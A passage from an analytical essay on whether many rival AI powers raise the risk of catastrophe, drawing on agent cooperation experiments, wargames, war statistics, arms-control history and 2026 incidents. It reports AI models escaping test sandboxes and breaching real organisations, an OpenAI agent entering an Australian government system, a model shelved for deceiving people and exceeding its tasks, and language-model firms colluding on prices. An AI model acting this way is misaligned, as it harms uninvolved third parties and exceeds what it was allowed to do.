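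Agents sometimes failed to coordinate even when all of them had instructions to favour the group. In one game, the agents harvested a resource that grows back unless they take too much. Google's Gemini agents did well in groups of four, but groups of 64 achieved only about half of the possible welfare. The agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did well at every group size.

In another game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. Groups of only public-spirited agents contributed too much because they had no way to agree on who should contribute. Governments could agree on this by talking, at least if each believed the others would do their share.

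To study conflict, Willis and colleagues changed the proportion of selfish agents. In a public goods game, each agent either keeps one unit or contributes it. The program doubles all contributions and divides them equally among everyone. With the Anthropic and OpenAI agents, welfare dropped sharply when the share of public-spirited agents fell to around 40%, rather than declining steadily as the share of selfish agents grew. This was apparently because many public-spirited agents cooperated only if enough others did.

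The researchers then simulated 512 users who could see each other's earnings and tended to copy the instructions and AI models of those who earned more. The table shows the results, with welfare measured from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Public-spirited agents, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Public-spirited agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
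| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Larger groups did much worse in all three games. The payoffs explain part of this in the public goods game. An agent that contributes one unit gets back 0.5 units in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so it loses almost twice as much in the larger group. Willis and colleagues add that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance. Such a group earns so much that other users copy its members.

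These results support the claim that cooperation gets harder with more actors and more selfish goals, but they apply poorly to a handful of governments. The smallest group had four members, so the experiment cannot show how two powers would differ from five. The agents are also anonymous, whereas governments often know who broke an agreement and can punish them. The findings probably apply better to large numbers of AI assistants working for different companies and users.

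Cooperation also failed in other experiments. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment called GovSim, in which most groups of AI agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, become free-riders in public goods games. Cooperation among people also typically declines in similar experiments, after starting fairly high, and researchers have tried to sustain it by letting players punish or reward one another.

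Promises and threats did not work very well in Payne's nuclear games. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and their opponents backed down on the next turn only 27% of the time. Nothing forced a model to carry out its threat, so the games did not test the binding commitments that some people hope AI will make possible.

*Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments in which language models acting as competing firms fixed prices or divided up a market without being told to. If two governments' AI systems cooperated in the same way, they might settle into mutual restraint that the governments had not managed to negotiate, or they might cooperate at both governments' expense. Markets are only weak evidence for either possibility, because firms interact repeatedly and can recover from a rival's cheating, while a government may not recover if its rival gains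 a decisive strategic advantage.

### Officials and experts in AI crises

Human players bring knowledge of laws, agencies and domestic politics that the fictional leaders in Payne's game hardly need. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, the exercise closest to a world of many AI powers. Participants play states, such as the United States and China, and developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, in a race towards "radically transformative" AI. The exercise began in a free-form version in 2018 and gained stricter rules in 2019.

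The organisers' lessons for policymakers were that AI could destabilise societies well before it becomes radically transformative, and that control over its development is very unequal, partly because the best models need so much computing power. They also concluded that governments will keep reacting to the effects of the previous generation of AI unless they regulate the pace of progress or prepare for new developments. These lessons are plausible, but a game about a race cannot establish that governments would choose to race. It is more useful for revealing problems that participants had not thought about, such as how little time they would have to respond.

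RAND runs a different kind of exercise, called "Day After AGI". Participants play senior members of the US National Security Council who must recommend a response to an AI crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. That works out at roughly 13 people per run. In a later report from the same series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs of a scenario in which the accidental release of a virus designed by AI causes a pandemic. The 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and other experts.

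European governments have tried the same method. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals had used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The scenario resembles the danger of unilateral deployment.

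Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 on how AI might affect national and global security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments start preparing now for the most challenging scenarios, because they are becoming more plausible and might arrive soon. It describes its findings as preliminary.

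In the RAND and European exercises, all the players belong to one government, and the scenario supplies everything that happens abroad. Such exercises can reveal that officials lack a legal power or don't know which agency is in charge, but not whether two governments would reach a deal, because no team plays the other government. The players also know that nobody will die and that they will be back at work the next day, so they may take risks that would terrify them in a real crisis. To find out whether five powers are more dangerous than two, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with different numbers of opposing teams. That would take little effort with language models, but with human players it would take a great deal of senior officials' time.

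## What history shows about many-power systems, dangerous technologies and arms control

Governments have faced rivals and new weapons for centuries, with their cities at risk. Their wars, accidents and broken treaties are therefore better evidence about behaviour than any exercise, where the players risk no such loss. But great power wars are rare, and scholars disagree about how to count the wars and the powers.

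### Two great powers or several

Waltz made the best-known case that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), and returned to it in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). When several powers are about equally strong, each depends on its allies, so the most reckless member of an alliance can drag in the rest. In 1914 Germany had to back Austria-Hungary, whose collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States did not need either of them for its own security, so it could stay out of the attack and put heavy financial pressure on Britain.

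Two rivals also watch each other closely, while each of several powers may leave a threat for the others to deal with. Waltz concludes that the typical danger is miscalculation among several powers and overreaction between two. He thinks overreaction is the lesser evil, because at worst it wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. That may be too optimistic for AI, since a government that mistook a rival's ordinary progress for a bid for dominance and bombed its data centres could start a much larger war.

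Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, took the opposite view. When there are several powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another, whereas two powers face each other in every dispute. Each power must also divide its attention among its rivals, which should slow arms races. This second argument applies poorly to AI, because a lead in AI counts against every rival at once, unlike an army stationed on one border.

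In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman (1984) argues that Waltz and his opponents, Deutsch and Singer, could both be right, because Waltz is mainly concerned with how concentrated power is, while Deutsch and Singer are mainly concerned with how tightly states cluster into hostile blocs. Wayman tested both ideas on the wars of the major powers between 1815 and 1965, counting power as concentrated when the top two states had more than half of the major powers' capabilities. Power was dispersed 34% of the time, and 27% of the wars began in those years, so dispersed power did not make wars more frequent. But the wars that began in those years tended to be larger. Three-quarters of them were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars that began when power was concentrated were small.

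Looser alliance blocs preceded less war in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but more war in the nineteenth. Wayman suggests that rising hostility in the nineteenth century may have both caused wars and led states to leave their blocs to keep their options open.

The finding about large wars gives Waltz some support, but it isn't really a comparison of two powers with five. The period always had at least four major powers, even during the two-thirds of it that Wayman classes as concentrated.

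Measuring blocs is just as difficult. On Wayman's measure, alliances in the 1950s were more sharply divided into two camps than at any time since the Napoleonic Wars. On a measure by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, the same decade was among the four least divided in this way, because that measure includes groups of minor states. It counts a cluster of Finland and Mongolia in 1960 as much as NATO.

Other studies also contradict one another. Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) lists research finding that equal power is safer, that unequal power is safer, and that equal power was safer in the nineteenth century but more dangerous in the twentieth. Some studies found no effect, including Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict* (1988), which examined European crises. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* found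 that wars between 1816 and 1992 tended to last longer when there were more great powers. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009) attributes the contradictions to the lack of a shared definition and measure. According to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), scholars still disagree about whether equal or unequal power is more likely to lead to military disputes.

Powell's own model may explain why. A weaker state is more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more. In the model, these effects make war impossible when each state's share of the benefits roughly matches its strength, and generally more likely as the gap grows. Suppose a state holds half of a disputed territory and its losses from war would equal 10% of the territory's value. It has no reason to fight unless its chance of victory exceeds 60%. If AI quickly raised that chance to 80%,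 the state would demand more, and a rival that doubted its willingness to fight might refuse. Studies that measure only how equal the powers are would miss this mismatch between strength and benefits. However, the model covers only two states and holds their relative strength fixed while they bargain.

Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that systems of three great powers are more prone to devastating war than systems of two or many, because any two can defeat the third and nobody is left to restore the balance. Motin also expects the two weaker powers to ally against the strongest. In Motin's example, three powers have 9, 6 and 3 units of strength. The weakest ends up with 5 units if it helps the strongest defeat the middle power, and with 6 if it helps the middle power defeat the strongest. Other theorists expect three powers to be peaceful, because if one attacked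 another, the third would always help the victim to stop the attacker from absorbing it. Motin's evidence is three ancient systems, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China. Each had three great powers, so they cannot show that two or five would have been more peaceful.

The modern evidence about two-power systems has a similar weakness. It comes mostly from one case, the Cold War, in which both powers also had nuclear weapons.

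### Whether great power war has become rarer

Great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that this is very unlikely to be luck. If great power wars had continued at the rate of 1495 to 1945, the chance of only one such war in the next 65 years would have been one in a thousand. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), put the chance of seven peaceful decades at 24.3% even if the risk of war had not changed. By his calculation, it would take about 150 years of peace to reject the idea that the risk is unchanged. A reader commenting on the forum post *I'm interviewing Bear Braumoeller about Only The Dead* asked how the two calculations can differ so much when both rely mainly on the same historical data.

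Braumoeller and Pinker probably differ because they count different wars. Braumoeller assumes a 2% chance of war each year, or about two wars a century. Pinker's one-in-a-thousand figure implies about 14 a century, if wars break out independently, so his count must include many smaller wars. The long peace is therefore fairly strong evidence that ordinary great power wars have become rarer, but weak evidence about the very largest wars, which were always rare. If those still occur twice a century, there is a 33% chance of one in the next 20 years.

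Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, looked at all 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The deadliest quarter of them began once every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and once every 12.8 years afterwards. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset kept the dates of the wars and repeatedly gave each war a death toll drawn at random from the record. In these simulations, 62% of the histories had a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The pattern since then would have to continue for about another hundred years to be convincing evidence of change. If the risk is constant, any given century has a 43% chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

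A test that needs another hundred years cannot distinguish a moderate improvement from luck. Clauset accepts this and rules out only a dramatic change.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts over 2,000 years, including civil wars and the killings under Stalin and Mao. They found no trend in the number of large conflicts over the last 500 years. They also calculated that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the worst wars are so rare that even a long record may not contain one.

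Braumoeller was most worried about escalation. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found that a war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the countries fighting it as the First World War. If 50 wars are fought in the next century, there is a 13% chance that one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. These estimates treat escalation as largely random, but a war between two nuclear powers could grow far larger than one between two small neighbours, and both sides would have more reason to stop it.

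Braumoeller also found that international orders (groups of states with shared rules) tend to keep the peace among their members but make war with other orders more likely. If that is right, five AI powers within one order could be safer than two that lead opposing orders.

### Rising powers and preventive attacks

Fearon's bargaining model predicts that a declining power may attack before it becomes too weak. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison identified sixteen cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. Even if these were a fair random sample, the true rate of war in such cases could plausibly be from about 48% to 93%.

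Critics doubt that the sample is fair, because deciding who was rising, who was ruling and which rivalries to include takes a good deal of judgement. Joseph Nye, Allison's colleague at Harvard, objected that the First World War owed much to Germany's fear of a rising Russia, as well as to Britain's fear of a rising Germany. That weakens Allison's account of the war but fits Fearon's model well. Neither of the two cases since 1945 led to war. If three in four such rivalries still ended in war, the chance of that would be only about 6%. Nuclear weapons may have changed the odds, but two cases are too few to tell.

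The most relevant case may be the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United States knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb, and some prominent people wanted to use or threaten force before it did. President Truman did not attack. The United States had only a small arsenal for most of that time, it was tired of war, and it could expect to survive as a great power after losing its monopoly. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to disempower it permanently would have a stronger motive to attack.

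States have often attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker countries. Iran bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1980, and Israel bombed it again in 1981. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, and Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Nearly all the targets belonged to countries without nuclear weapons.

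In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when governments attacked other countries' nuclear programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. They found that this was more likely when the two countries had already fought each other, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The last finding is some of the best historical support for the fear that diverging interests would make a world of AI powers more dangerous.

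Great powers have been more cautious with each other. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and sounded out the Soviet Union, which showed no interest. In 1969 Soviet officials asked how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China, and Washington discouraged it. Both times, the would-be attacker had to worry about a third power's reaction, so having more powers may have helped keep the peace.

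Attacks have also backfired. Before the 1981 raid, Iraq's nuclear weapons effort was limited and poorly organised. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started a much larger secret programme, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Sabotage of AI projects could have the same effect if governments responded by hiding their computing.

### Risks that governments took alone

The first atomic test is an example of one government risking everyone's lives without asking the rest of the world for consent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, recount that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller thought a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. Physicists later found flaws in the calculation, but some worry remained until the test in July 1945.

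Rivalry only partly explains this decision. Fear of a German bomb helped start the programme, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. The United States was still at war with Japan, but Japan was not close to having a bomb. The United States took the risk when no other country could, much like the sole power in Bostrom's Type-0 case, which goes ahead because it believes a technology is safe.

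The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but nuclear scientists have made serious mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as expected, because the bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would barely react. Fallout sickened people on inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times. In the worst known case, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people in 1979, and the government blamed tainted meat. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but restraint by one side does little to end a trust dilemma if the other side cannot see it. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme in the following years, and some who worked on it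 later said they had assumed the Americans were lying.

False alarms put many more people at risk. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. Officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. Petrov's alarm followed in 1983. In 1995, after the Cold War had ended, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. People caught each error, but they had only minutes to do so. The number of near misses is weak evidence of how likely the next one is to end badly.

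Leaders have also knowingly traded safety for military advantage. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if they could not reach him. According to Stafford and colleagues, he knew this made it more likely that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a nuclear war.

Stafford and colleagues built a race model to explain when states take such risks. In the model, a state close behind a bitter rival cuts corners to win, while one that is far behind or faces a milder rival waits until it understands the technology better. The Soviet biological programme loosely fits this pattern, but the American nuclear tests do not, because the United States took those risks while it was ahead.

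### How far nuclear weapons spread

In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil began work that could have led to a bomb and then stopped.

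Several causes probably kept nuclear weapons from spreading as widely as forecast. Making highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. American protection gave many allies less need for their own bomb, and American pressure stopped some that wanted one anyway. The forecasts may also have helped prevent the spread they predicted by leading governments to negotiate a treaty.

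The number of holders matters a great deal if each adds an independent risk. If each holder has the 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophic use assumed earlier, the risk over 50 years is 36% with nine holders and would be 63% with twenty.

Experience since 1945 offers a rough check on that assumption. Countries have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has used them in war since Nagasaki. If each country had a 0.5% chance of using them in any year, the chance of such a record would be only 8%. At 0.1%, it would be 61%. The record makes the higher figure unlikely, but it is consistent with both 0.1% and almost no risk. It also covers only governments, which are easier to deter than a terrorist group with a pathogen.

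Nuclear weapons spread slowly even when the knowledge leaked. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and still needed four years to match the first American bomb. By comparison, the leading open-weight AI model is about three months behind the best public one as of December 2026.

### Treaties that lasted and treaties that failed

If cooperation gets harder with more parties, large treaties should do worse than small ones. The table compares five agreements.

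| Agreement | Parties | Ways to check compliance | Clash of interests | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 5 | Large warships are hard to hide | Severe once Japan wanted equality | Japan withdrew in the 1930s |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About 190 | International inspections | Moderate | Few new nuclear states, but some cheating and one withdrawal |
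| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Almost 190 | No inspections | Seemed mild | Massive Soviet cheating |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | 198 | Reports and air sampling | Mild once substitutes existed | Nearly all the banned substances phased out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | Inspections of stockpiles and industry | Mild for most states | All declared stockpiles destroyed by 2023, but Syria broke the treaty |

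The number of parties explains very little about how well these agreements worked, since the smallest collapsed and the largest was the most successful. The number of parties that could do serious damage by cheating is a better guide. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not build a bomb quickly, whereas one large cheater was enough to defeat the purpose of the Biological Weapons Convention.

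The biological and chemical weapons treaties both ban weapons that most armies can do without, but only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate, which oversaw the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of weapons. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the biological treaty, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. Biological inspections would be harder in any case, because a small laboratory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next. AI has the same problem, since one data centre can train a medical model or a military one.

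Inspections cannot preserve an agreement that a major power no longer wants. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tonnes of large warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Each country could count the others' ships, but Japan came to see the ratio as humiliating and dangerous, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. An AI agreement that fixed China's computing power at a fraction of America's might fail in the same way, even if verification worked perfectly.

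The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while its other members promise never to acquire them. It has lasted partly because most of its members are safer if their neighbours have no bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the treaty together during the Cold War because both wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small. Rival AI leaders might likewise find it easier to restrict everyone else than to restrict themselves.

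The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting members' trade in the banned chemicals with non-members and creating a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. When emissions of one banned gas rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air in South Korea and Japan. The emissions then fell. But the chemicals were mostly refrigerants and propellants, so no country expected to gain global dominance by producing more of them.

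Governments also tend to sign treaties giving up weapons they do not much want, so the success of existing treaties probably overstates the chance of limiting something as valuable as advanced AI. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of inspections from the effect of shared interests.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments ran the nuclear and biological weapons programmes, but private companies develop most frontier AI and sell it to millions of customers. A government that signs an AI treaty must therefore control firms that may have more expertise than its regulators. The Montreal Protocol also constrained private companies, but chemical firms could sell substitutes for the products they gave up. An AI company that stopped developing better models might have nothing comparable to sell.

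AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Someone who steals a bomb's design still needs uranium to build it, but Stafford and colleagues point out that anyone who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon, and that criminals have already stolen and used American cyberweapons. A stolen AI model may need only a few chips to run. Inspectors can confirm that a warhead has been destroyed, but they can't confirm that every copy of a model has been deleted.

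Rapid progress in AI would strain any treaty modelled on past ones. Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for about twelve years before it opened for signature, and destroying the stockpiles took another 26 years after it came into force. Barnett's slowest estimate is that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of more than 500,000 in twelve years. A limit on computing power that seemed strict when talks began would be meaningless by the time anyone signed. An AI treaty would therefore need either much faster negotiations or rules that tighten automatically.

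Finally, AI may act on its own. A stored warhead does nothing until somebody launches it, and in every Cold War false alarm a person made the final decision. A pathogen can spread without anyone's decision, but it cannot anticipate how people will fight it. An AI system with its own goals might copy itself, mislead inspectors or persuade someone to release it. Past arms control offers no guidance on this problem, because inspectors have only had to deal with deception by people.

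## What developers and armed forces have done with AI: releases, incidents and a near miss

Companies and armed forces already use AI under pressure from rivals. Their systems fall short of transformative AI, but their use provides evidence from real competition with real victims, which simulations and comparisons with nuclear weapons cannot. Their conduct in 2026 bears mainly on the claims that some actor will unilaterally deploy something dangerous and that advanced AI makes war between great powers more likely.

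### Holding back while others continue

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

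On that estimate, the world gains only 5% to 7% of the six weeks as extra time. Competition probably explains much of the loss, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about a week after its release. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.2 back for six weeks, the public would have waited about eight days longer for a model that good. They would have waited the full six weeks longer only if OpenAI, and probably Google, had also held back.

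The delay could still be worth more than two or three days. Better security makes a model harder to steal, and in a trust dilemma, a company that visibly slows down may persuade a rival to do the same. But rivals can't easily see how much research Anthropic continues internally. Six weeks is also a small sacrifice for a company near the front, so the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a pause long enough to lose its position.

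In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

This decision counts against the simplest race models, in which a company under pressure always cuts back on safety. But it was a fairly easy case, because customers don't want an assistant that deceives them, so OpenAI's commercial interest matched the public's interest in safety. A model that customers loved and that endangered only third parties would be a harder test. The decision also didn't delay OpenAI much, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out the following month.

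Rivalry has discouraged restraint more plainly in government. According to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), President Trump called off an executive order on AI hours before the expected signing. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". That was his stated reason, though politicians may cite a rival to justify dropping a measure they already disliked.

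### Publishing the weights

Companies in three countries published the weights of large models within about six weeks: Mistral (France) in late October, Moonshot (China) on 4 November and Amazon (United States) on 1 December.

As a precaution, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model with the rest. Users can download the model and train it further, and some may restore what Moonshot removed.

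Moonshot took a course between racing and holding back, which are the only choices in many race models. Its precaution shows that competition does not eliminate concern for safety, but also that a partial measure may achieve little when the technology is improving so fast.

Amazon's model, Ergo, was weaker than Kimi, so an attacker who could already download Kimi probably gained little from Ergo. Amazon could therefore reason that keeping Ergo private would protect nobody, and every publisher except the one with the strongest model can reason the same way. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon promoted Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, so rivalry was also a reason to publish it.

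These releases confirm part of the argument behind the unilateralist's curse. Several actors under different governments can publish models, and a ban in any one of the three countries would have left two of the models available. The rest of the argument concerns harmful actions that most actors would reject, and the releases don't confirm it. Nobody has shown that other developers considered them a mistake, and open models also help researchers and defenders.

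A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to cut off people who misuse the model. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using Claude to collect information on American naval forces and build targeting material. Anthropic could intervene because people reach Claude through its services. Moonshot would have no such control over someone running Kimi on their own machines. The case also shows that a state can use frontier AI against an AI power without being an AI power itself.

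### Tests that reached real targets

Developers can also endanger others without deciding to release anything. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found that more organisations were affected than it had first announced.

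The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. In the tests, Claude was told to attack fictional targets and that it had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. In one incident, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the repository removed it. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

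Meta and Google had similar failures, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The three incidents in Anthropic's first review involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Failures this rare still happen because developers now run so many tests. The organisations whose systems Claude entered had not agreed to take part. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

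Whether additional developers make such accidents more likely depends partly on whether their mistakes are independent, and the evidence suggests they are not. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. OpenAI has reported that its models also went beyond their intended boundaries in tests by outside evaluators, including the British government's AI Security Institute. When several companies make the same kind of mistake within months, a sole developer would quite possibly have made it too. This supports the versions of the probability model in which actors share much of their error and adding actors raises the risk more slowly.

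More developers can also mean more chances to discover a mistake. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about six months by then, and might have remained so without that disclosure. This supports the argument that a sole developer would search its systems for faults less thoroughly, although OpenAI found its own first case without a rival's prompting.

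In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed the targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgement in September, after finding that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. In a re-creation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own or tried to hide what it had done.

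Carelessness by both the models and the people testing them therefore caused these accidents. They resemble Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability on a tiny scale, in that the developers went ahead because they misjudged the danger. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its testing before release.

Accidents can also cross borders. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a portal that Services Australia administers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Holmes's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that the agent reached non-public data and that Australia began checking whether it had breached other government systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident three months after it happened.

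In *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert argues that the breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI causing hostile acts without a political decision. Australia is an American ally, and Albanese could take the matter up with OpenAI's chief executive. If the same agent had entered a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that an American company had done it by mistake. A government that expects covert sabotage of its AI projects might well not believe it. The Australian case shows that such an intrusion can happen, but it is little guide to how a hostile government would respond.

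### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a much more dangerous mistake. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

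The claim was false. As Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts from CNN's story, the error developed in several steps:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
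4. The military prepared to board the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the mistake and called the operation off.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air. The article also says that a Special Operations Command analyst discovered the use of AI, whereas most accounts credit officials who reviewed the report. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

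The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the region, did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Dozens of headlines around the world therefore rely on CNN's reporting alone. Four sources make it likely that something of this kind happened, but outsiders can't check the details.

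One of the four told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the episode could have led to human extinction. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, and that the mistake could have started a wider conflict in the wrong circumstances.

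The restrained version is easier to defend, because a war would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to answer with force, and both governments to fail to contain the fighting. Three earlier incidents caused diplomatic crises but did not lead to fighting. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and inspectors found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, and the United States blamed outdated maps. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane.

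Three cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk of war. If each had carried a 20% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war all three times would still have been 51%. China is also far stronger now, and a boarding during the Iran war would have come at a worse moment. It is fair to say that the incident CNN reported almost started a serious crisis, but saying that it almost started a war assumes the worst about several later decisions that nobody had to make.

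The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before. Small risks add up if such errors continue. If each error had a 1% chance of leading to war, twenty of them would carry an 18% chance.

### Whether AI or rivalry was to blame

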